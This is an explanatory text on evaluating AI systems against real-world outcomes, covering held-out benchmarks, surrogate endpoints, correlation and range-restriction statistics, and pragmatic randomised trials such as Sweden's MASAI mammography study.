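Holding out a site or a period is a harder test than setting aside a random sample, which contains only the kinds of cases the developers already had. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, illustrates the difference. AI agents develop a solution using provided cases, and graders then score it on hidden ones. On five tasks whose provided cases resembled the hidden ones, scores on the provided cases were at most 3.1 points higher than scores on the hidden cases. The gap was larger where the hidden cases tested something new. Overall, the three strongest models scored 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones. The agents' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their 80% intervals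 contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs.

Testing a model on data from a held-out hospital helps only if that hospital differs from the others in a way that matters to the buyer. In the chest-tube example, testing on a second hospital's archive did not reveal that the model was faulty.

According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), engineers at the image-sharing site test new ranking models on visits from after the training period. But the logs record users' reactions only to images that the old model showed them, so they contain no reactions to images that only the new model would choose.

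The mix of inputs in a benchmark often differs from the mix in the field. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks. Managing chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the questions, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. For preventive care, the figures were 2.7% and 23%. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and nine of those came from the newer, conversational benchmarks. Doctor visits are an imperfect comparison, because people may ask a chatbot about different things. A developer with access to its users' questions could use a sample of those instead.

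Silent mode adds the live data feed. In an archive every blood result is complete, but on a ward a result may arrive an hour after the system needed it. Silent mode also prevents feedback, but it can take a long time. Suppose that 0.5% of a hospital's scans show a tumour and the classifier finds 80% of them. To measure that detection rate to within about 8 percentage points, the hospital needs about 100 tumours, or 20,000 scans. At 100 scans a day, this takes more than six months, during which the classifier may flag tumours that the radiologists miss.

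A hospital can turn such results into a decision by validating the classifier locally. It writes down the minimum performance it will accept, checks the version it intends to install, and chooses a threshold. Differences between hospitals using Epic's sepsis model showed that a hospital can't safely copy the threshold from elsewhere. The hospital can also ask its radiologists to read old scans with the classifier's help, although they may work differently when no patient depends on the result.

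After launch, the correct answer may arrive late or never. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper by the travel website Booking.com, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a guest will write a review, which nobody can check until after the trip. In the meantime, the company plots the model's outputs. A model that separates two groups well tends to produce two clear peaks, so another shape is an early sign of a fault. The plot doesn't measure accuracy, so a hospital using a tumour classifier would also have to follow up patients, including some the classifier didn't flag. Following up only flagged patients would show how many alerts were false but not how many tumours were missed.

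### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

These designs evaluate one system at a time, so they don't show whether a benchmark predicts field results for other systems. Medical researchers face a similar problem, because they often can't wait for the outcome that matters. Instead, they measure a substitute for it, called a surrogate endpoint. For example, they use the adenoma detection rate as a surrogate for cancers prevented. The FDA has approved drugs based on surrogates and publishes a table of them, which *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) cites.

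The statistician Ross Prentice formally defined a surrogate in 1989, and *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) restates his definition. A measure is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Prentice's main criterion is that, among patients with the same surrogate result, the outcome must not depend on the treatment. For example, if a polyp detector prevents cancer only by raising the detection rate, patients whose doctors have equal detection rates should have the same cancer risk with or without the detector. Researchers check this by using regression to see whether the estimated treatment effect disappears once they adjust for the surrogate (*Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, 2022).

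*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how a treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome it stands in for, even if the two are perfectly correlated. Similarly, customers who get correct answers from a chatbot may be more satisfied than those who don't, but an update that makes its answers more accurate might also slow the chatbot so much that satisfaction falls.

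Statisticians therefore began to compare whole trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome. They plot one effect against the other, with one point per trial, and calculate R², the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this method to AI products, treating each change to a product as a trial. Schultzberg proves that a score can meet Prentice's criterion for every change and still be useless for predicting the effect of the next one. Suppose the score is the length of a chatbot's answers, and updates affect customer satisfaction only through length, but customers like longer answers after some updates and dislike them after others. The criterion holds for each update, yet a rise in length doesn't predict whether satisfaction will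 rise. Conversely, if every update raises a score and satisfaction by the same amount through separate routes, the criterion fails but the score predicts the change in satisfaction perfectly.

Noise can make a good surrogate look poor. Companies have only estimates of each effect, so

observed R² = reliability of score effects × reliability of field effects × true R²

Reliability here means the share of the variation in estimated effects that is real rather than noise. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support agent, the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the observed R² is 0.24. A company that knows the standard errors of its tests can subtract the noise and estimate the true R².

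Even with a true R² of 0.6, the company would need field tests for most decisions. Suppose it accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that fails to help customers, and the same risk of rejecting one that would help. In the example, it could release a change without a field test only if the score rose by at least 2.94 points, and reject one without a field test only if the score fell by at least 3.02. It could release 14% of changes and reject 6% this way, leaving 80% for field tests. Once the company starts releasing changes based on the score alone, it no longer learns whether they help customers, so Schultzberg recommends field-testing a random sample of them anyway.

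Automated graders can add an error that extra test items won't remove. In the same example, the grader marks 90% of the old version's correct answers as correct, but only 87% of the new version's. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a fall of 0.25 points.

### Correlations found so far

An equivalent study of an AI benchmark would record a score and a field outcome for many systems, and register its prediction before anyone saw the outcomes. Few studies come close to this design, and those that report a correlation compare different things.

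Booking.com compared successful models with proposed replacements. For each pair, it measured the gain in accuracy on stored data and the change in a business measure such as bookings. Motohashi (2019) reproduces the company's account of the comparison in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* and summarizes the result as no correlation between the two measurements.

Schultzberg analysed 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the field outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

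In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should aim for predictive validity, meaning that how systems rank on the benchmark predicts how they rank elsewhere. They cite a 149-team contest whose organisers ranked AI agents for industrial maintenance on public tasks and then on hidden ones.

Williams and colleagues, whose replays of ChatGPT conversations forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, compared their forecasts for three models with the rates after release.

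| Comparison | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour (Williams and colleagues) | 20 categories for each of 3 models | 0.91, on a logarithmic scale |
| Public and hidden ranks for planning (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues) | 20 teams | 0.69 |
| Public and hidden ranks for carrying out tasks (same contest) | 13 teams | −0.13 |
| Effects on headline ratings and on clicks (Schultzberg) | 183 tests | About 0.15, after correcting for noise |
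| Gains in accuracy and in business results (Booking.com) | Pairs of old and new models | None found |

The 0.91 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and even a crude forecast will correlate highly with the later rates. For the nine kinds of forbidden content, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.92 with the later rates, but using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.88.

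Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before seeing the outcomes, they replaced those forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. Once they had seen the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. Their main hypothesis was that the replays would predict outcomes better than assuming no change, and none of the three versions of the analysis supported it. Because they had registered this hypothesis, they could not quietly replace it with one that made their results look better.

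The contest compared one set of test tasks with another, so it provides little evidence about use in a factory. Its samples were also small. The 95% interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and that around 0.69 from about 0.36 to 0.87. On the planning tasks, average scores fell by 11.3 points from the public to the hidden set.

Booking.com's gains in accuracy may have had little effect because good models mostly make the same predictions. In an example on Motohashi's slides, an old model is right 80% of the time, and a new one corrects half of those errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases. The two differ in only 15% of cases, so most customers would see no change. *Learning to Match* (2018) adds that the way a website uses a model's output may matter more than the model's accuracy.

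The weak result for headlines is unsurprising, because the ratings measured clarity and a vague headline may attract more clicks. A score that predicts one outcome well can predict another poorly. Pinterest's tests on stored data predicted clicks in field tests very well but did not reliably predict how often users saved images, the company's main measure of success. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) reports an extreme case from controlled experiments, in which intervals that contained 95% of the values of the benchmarked quantity contained only 10% of the values of another quantity that mattered in deployment.

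*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging field result. It covers ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Customers were more satisfied with versions that failed fewer of the bank's own tests. The bank calls the correlation strong but gives no figure, and it had already used the test scores to discard unpromising versions.

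The size of the effect differed greatly between Nubank's agents. For card deliveries, the best versions cut the failure rate by 20–25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37. For debt management, the failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 11 and 15 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own tests, so the bank would have to establish the relationship between failure rate and satisfaction separately for each.

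Results in other fields are also mixed. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) cites eight studies in which the system most accurate on stored data did not do best with users, and three in which tests on stored data predicted results with users. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlate only weakly with clinical performance. In robotics, by contrast, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) cites a study in which simulator scores correlated with real-world performance.

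### Choosing among the best systems

A correlation also depends on how varied the systems are. Suppose benchmark scores and field results have a correlation of 0.8 across all tumour classifiers, good and bad. The scores then account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in field results, and other factors account for the rest.

A hospital considers only the best classifiers, whose scores vary half as much. Half the spread means a quarter of the variance, so the part due to the scores shrinks from 0.64 to 0.16. The other part stays at 0.36, because local scanners and staff matter just as much as before. The scores now account for 0.16 / 0.52, or 31%, of the variation, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.55. Statisticians call this range restriction. In general,

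r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation across all systems, u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread across all systems, and r′ is the correlation in the narrower group. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere.

| Spread of scores | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two random systems does better in the field |
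|---|---|---|
| All systems | 0.80 | 80% |
| Half as wide | 0.55 | 69% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.32 | 60% |

The last column assumes that scores and field results follow bell curves. A benchmark can track years of progress and still be a poor guide for choosing among the best systems. A buyer with a short list needs the correlation among systems about as good as those on the list, and a study that included much weaker systems will overstate it.

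Leading systems often have very similar scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, excluded four others because the best model barely outscored the median one. In the planning part of the industrial contest, 20 teams shared only eight different public scores.

Range restriction may also have affected Booking.com's result, since the company compared new models with ones that had already succeeded. If the scores of the compared models varied only a quarter as much as those of all possible models, a correlation of 0.5 would fall to about 0.14, which is hard to distinguish from zero without a large sample. The published result isn't enough to determine whether this happened.

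### Operational and compliance data

Companies and regulators already collect logs, complaints and accident reports about deployed systems. Researchers could compare benchmark scores with these records, but Lin and colleagues warn that data collected to monitor systems may not be suitable for comparing one system with another.

Field results often give the number of failures without the amount of use, which makes failure rates impossible to compare. For example, a company that reports 30 crashes in 10 million miles has a quarter of the crash rate of one that reports 12 in 1 million miles. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but it does not adjust its crash counts for mileage. Several reports may describe the same crash, some details are unverified, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

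Even when mileage is known, the recorded event may not measure safety. A company that tests on difficult roads, or tells its drivers to take over early, will report more disengagements to California. The state's motor vehicle department says these reports are not meant for comparing companies.

Such data are still useful for finding new kinds of failure and deciding what to investigate. They can also show changes in a single system, as long as its use and the reporting rules stay the same. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to test, then specify the outcome, the number of opportunities for failure, the setting, how people record events, and who has access to the data. A hospital that wants to know what share of tumours its classifier misses must record every scan from the first day, including those without an alert, because it may not be able to reconstruct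 the records later.

Unreported failures can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A fails on 20 scans in 1,000 and its users report 90% of the failures, while classifier B fails on 40 and its users report 40%. The records will show 18 failures for A and 16 for B, so B will look slightly better although it fails twice as often. If users of both reported the same share of failures, the records would understate both failure rates but rank the classifiers correctly.

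Private data are harder to work around. The organisations with the best field records usually built or operate the systems, so they have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still include them, because an outsider often can't do the study at all. They ask these organisations to publish their definitions and methods and, where possible, let others repeat the analysis.

The benchmark scores in these comparisons are often unreliable too. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported results for the same measure, they disagreed by more than 5% about half the time. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Such noise would lower any correlation that researchers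 found between benchmark scores and field outcomes.

A convincing study would also need many systems. If the correlation of 0.69 had come from 100 systems instead of 20 teams, its confidence interval would have narrowed to roughly 0.57–0.78. No hospital will try 100 tumour classifiers, so hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a missed tumour and then pool their results.

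## Randomised trials in ordinary use

A randomised trial can give a good estimate of what would have happened to the same patients without the classifier, which pooled records can't show. To guide a purchase, the trial should also be pragmatic, meaning that it tests the classifier in ordinary use.

### Running a pragmatic trial

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether a tumour classifier would help its patients. The trial should include everyone who has a scan, even if the image is poor, and the hospitals' own radiologists should use the software after the supplier's normal training. The comparison group should receive the hospitals' current care. If radiologists already use an older classifier, they should keep using it for that group, because the hospitals are deciding whether to replace it.

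Researchers can get outcomes from pathology reports and cancer registries, which cost little to use and require no extra contact with patients. But researchers who rely on convenient records may measure the wrong thing. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening*, give the example of health projects that measure how much people engage with messages because health itself is harder to track. They want researchers to explain how such a measure relates to people's welfare, and to register the outcomes and analysis publicly before collecting data.

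The main analysis should be by intention to treat, which compares the groups as randomised, whether or not anyone used the system. Suppose half of all tumours are easy to see and half are hard. Without the classifier, radiologists miss 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Radiologists given the classifier use it only for the hard scans, where it cuts their miss rate to 24%. They miss 17% overall, so the intention-to-treat analysis correctly shows an improvement of 3 percentage points. An analyst who counted only the scans on which radiologists used the classifier would compare 24% with the control group's 20% and wrongly conclude that it did harm.

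The hospitals may also want to know how much the classifier helps when radiologists do use it:

effect where used = difference between groups / difference in share of use

Here, dividing 3 points by 0.5 gives 6 points, which matches the fall from 30% to 24%. The calculation assumes that having the classifier available changes nothing on scans where radiologists leave it off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention to treat as the main analysis and the 6-point figure as a secondary check. The 3-point figure is usually more relevant to a buyer, which can install the software but can't make radiologists turn it on.

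### Patients, sites or start dates

Randomising individual patients requires the fewest people. It works if the system gives a separate output for each patient and staff can use it for one patient and not the next. It works less well if radiologists learn from the alerts and get better at reading scans without them, because the comparison group then benefits too. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns of the same problem in crossover trials, in which each clinician works both with and without the system.

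A system's decision about one patient can also affect others. If software moves one patient up a queue for biopsies, others wait longer. Wilder and Zhou say that trials of systems that allocate a limited resource should ideally randomise whole populations. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* likewise recommends randomising groups, such as clinics, when the technology supports a team's work.

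Randomising whole sites, known as cluster randomisation, takes more patients. People at one hospital share doctors and scanners, so their outcomes tend to be similar and each additional patient adds less information. Researchers multiply the sample size for an individually randomised trial by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per site, and ρ is the within-site correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. With 50 patients per site and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so a trial that needed 1,000 people per group now needs 1,980. The table shows the effect of larger sites.

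| Patients per site | Design effect | Patients per group | Sites per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 1,980 | 40 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 4,980 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 20,980 | 21 |

With ρ = 0.02, a site can provide at most as much information as 1/0.02 = 50 independent patients. A trial with five hospitals per group could therefore never provide as much information as a trial of 1,000 individually randomised patients, however long it ran. The formula assumes that sites are of equal size. Researchers also have to estimate ρ from earlier studies, which is one reason the 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers publish the value from each trial.

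In a stepped-wedge trial, every site begins without the system and starts using it at a randomly chosen time. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for such a trial in Brazil, where cities will switch in phases from ordinary chest X-ray readings to readings with AI. The researchers expect the design to be more acceptable because every city eventually gets the software, and a phased start suits a national programme's logistics. They can compare each city with itself as well as with the others, which makes the estimate more precise. The simple design effect above doesn't apply to stepped-wedge trials.

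The main danger is a trend over time, because most of the data with AI come from late in the trial. The table shows a trial with four sites.

| Site | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual care | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| B | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI | AI |
| C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI |
| D | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI |

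Suppose the AI has no effect, but better scanners raise detection by 1 percentage point per quarter at every site. The average quarter with AI comes two quarters later than the average quarter without it, so a simple comparison would make the AI appear to raise detection by 2 points. Researchers can remove this error by comparing sites with and without AI in the same quarter.

A single hospital that installs the software for everyone on one day has no other sites to compare itself with. Wilder and Zhou advise such a hospital to at least project its earlier trend forward and compare the new results with that projection. If detection was already rising, a simple before-and-after comparison could show a gain even if the software had slowed the improvement.

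### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in Sweden's ordinary breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups, and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and low-risk cases went to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

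The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

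| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers set that margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

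The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. ecancer reports the 12% reduction as an established effect, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls it non-significant. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need nearly 600,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

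The strongest practical result is the 44% fall in radiologists' screen-reading workload reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A screening programme short of radiologists could adopt the method for that reason alone, if it accepts the 20% margin.

The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. The 76 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78.4% even if no interval cancers had been prevented.

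Some of these women may have benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The expert panel thinks benefit from earlier treatment is more likely, since most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round would provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer new cancers among the same women if the AI found cancers early.

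Other studies suggest that the gain in detection depends on how a programme uses the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram and AI support raised detection by 13.8%, compared with 29% in MASAI. In another trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection stayed about the same. The review calculates an average for the three studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a non-randomised study of 463,094 women in routine German screening, in which 6.7 cancers per 1,000 were found with AI and 5.7 without.

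MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with less experienced staff might get a different result.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

The final MASAI results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined the trial. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A hospital that buys Transpara now may well get a later version.

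Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that conventional randomised trials are too slow and too static for algorithms that keep changing. The problem is worse for general-purpose models. METR (2026) reports that four new leading models came out during one trial of AI in biology, and that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

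Researchers can decide whether to let the supplier update the software during a trial based on what they want to test. If they keep one version throughout, as the 2026 guidelines advise, they learn what that version did. Allowing updates shows them what a subscriber would get, but they can't easily attribute the result to any one version. Fosset and colleagues favour pragmatic trials inside ordinary workflows, partly because these could also detect drift in a model's performance.

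Two other proposals would use the results of an old trial to evaluate a new model. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, call their design BRIDGE. It suits models that flag high-risk patients for a further step, such as an MRI scan. In the old trial, researchers randomly assigned the patients whom the old model flagged to have the scan or usual care. A new model will flag some of the same patients and some different ones, so

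effect for the new model = c × effect where both models flag + (1 − c) × effect where only the new one does

Here c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags. If c is 0.5 and the scan prevents six advanced cancers per 1,000 patients flagged by both models and two per 1,000 flagged only by the new one, it prevents four per 1,000 overall. The old trial has already measured the effect in patients whom both models flag, so researchers need new patients mainly to measure the effect in those whom only the new model flags.

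Nercessian and colleagues measured this overlap among the 5% of patients with the highest risk scores. It was 46.6% for two successive breast cancer models, 49.6% for two models that read electrocardiograms, and 64.8% for two sepsis models. It was only 2.5% when the older breast model estimated breast density instead of cancer risk.

They then simulated a trial of MRI scans for women whom the newer breast cancer model flagged. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. With BRIDGE, 9,503 of them could come from a completed trial of the older model, which would save about $2.85 million in scans.

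Reusing the data is valid only if patients with the same model output would have had the same results in either trial. The patients, outcome definitions, treatments and measurements must be similar, and doctors must follow both models' recommendations in the same way. For example, if more high-risk women now take a drug that prevents breast cancer, the old trial will overstate how many cancers there are to find.

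BRIDGE would save more money than time. Researchers would have to run the models on about 408,000 women's mammograms to find the 10,889 new women, whom only the new model flags, and the conventional trial needs just as many to find its 20,392. They would still have to wait three years to see which women developed advanced cancer, and the new model could itself be out of date by then.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, avoid recruiting anyone new, but usually get a range instead of a single estimate. They compare the new model's output for each patient with the outputs of the models in the old trial, and rely on three assumptions:

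- When a model raises no alert, doctors act as they would without a model.
- For the same patient and the same output, a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome, because doctors have more reason to trust it.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

Suppose a hospital has trial data on an old alarm and wants to install a more accurate one. The table shows what the data imply about survival with the new alarm.

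| Share of patients | New alarm | Evidence from the old trial | Lowest possible survival | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No alert | 90% survived without an alert | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | Alert | 80% survived with an alert from the old alarm | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | Alert | Nobody like them received an alert | 0% | 100% |
| All | | | 79% | 93% |

If 70% of the patients in the third row survived without an alert, overall survival with the old alarm was 86%. The new alarm could therefore be up to 7 points better or 7 points worse. Chen and Oberst accept that their bounds are pessimistic. If the hospital assumes that alerts don't harm the patients in the third row, the lowest possible value in that row rises to 70%, and the new alarm must be at least as good as the old one.

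The first assumption could easily fail, since a radiologist who trusts a classifier may look less carefully at scans it doesn't flag. Researchers can test this by comparing unflagged patients between the two groups of a trial. To test the second assumption, they need at least two models of different accuracy in the same trial. If patients do worse with the more accurate model when both give the same output, the assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in each trial.

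Their simulation also shows why an update's higher accuracy alone doesn't justify installing it. The more accurate of two new models flagged the patients most likely to fall ill, but doctors were already watching them, so the alerts added little. The less accurate model flagged patients doctors would otherwise have overlooked, and more patients survived when doctors used it.

Both methods depend on finding cases where the old and new models give the same output. Such cases are common when the model only decides whether to raise an alert, but two versions of a chatbot rarely give the same answer word for word. Researchers would first have to group answers by what they advise, and assume that differences in wording don't affect what people do.

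### The 2026 guidelines

The 2026 guidelines cover trials that randomly give people access to AI and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Four of their five principles come from Shadish, Cook and Campbell: construct validity, external validity, internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference) and statistical conclusion validity (whether the numbers support the claim). The fifth is transparency. The guidelines contain 33 recommendations based on these principles, including the following.

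| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| People in the comparison group use AI anyway | Track actual use, and randomise whole groups if use is likely to spread |
| AI comes with a better interface | Give the comparison group the same interface with the AI features turned off |
| Graders favour one group | Hide which group produced each piece of work |
| Benefits hide harms | Measure harms in the same way in both groups, including loss of skill and over-reliance |
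| Researchers choose the best-looking result | Register one main outcome in advance and publish data and code |
| Something goes wrong during the trial | Set numerical thresholds in advance for pausing or stopping |

The guidelines also set a stricter significance threshold for new claims about AI, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. They allow a looser threshold for replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. MASAI would qualify for the looser threshold, which matters for its sensitivity result (p = 0.031) but not for its increase in detection (p = 0.0021), which already meets the stricter one.

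A template helps researchers avoid claiming too much. For MASAI, it would read roughly: among women at four Swedish screening sites, assignment to AI-supported reading rather than reading by two radiologists multiplied the rate of interval cancers over two years by 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The template also requires researchers to state that applying the result elsewhere needs further evidence.

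Some of the recommendations suit explanatory trials better than pragmatic ones. Giving both arms an identical interface isolates the effect of the AI, but a hospital buys the interface and the AI together. Screen recordings, which the guidelines suggest for tracking use, may change how people work, and a trial monitored this closely would score lower on PRECIS-2. A hospital could use the software's ordinary logs instead.

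The document acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better trials. It also says that small teams may struggle to meet them all, and that adopting only some gives limited protection. For example, registering a trial does little to prevent selective reporting if the researchers don't publish all the outcomes. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on such trials. They describe shared resources that could reduce the burden, including standard sets of tasks and systems that keep track of model versions.

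### Rare failures and unacceptable risks

Even a trial as large as MASAI provides little information about very rare failures. If none of the 53,043 women in its AI group had suffered a particular harm, the 3/n rule would imply only that the risk was probably below 1 in 17,700. A trial comparing two groups would need about 2.4 million people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a harm from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Only monitoring after release is likely to cover that many people.

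Researchers can limit more common risks by checking results during the trial. The MASAI team did this for the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, so there was no sign that the software was causing them to miss more cancers.

Other harms are too serious to risk in a trial. No ethics board would let researchers randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot they suspected of encouraging suicide, or ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus with a model's help. In biology, researchers can measure whether AI helps people with safer laboratory tasks, but METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect. It advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.
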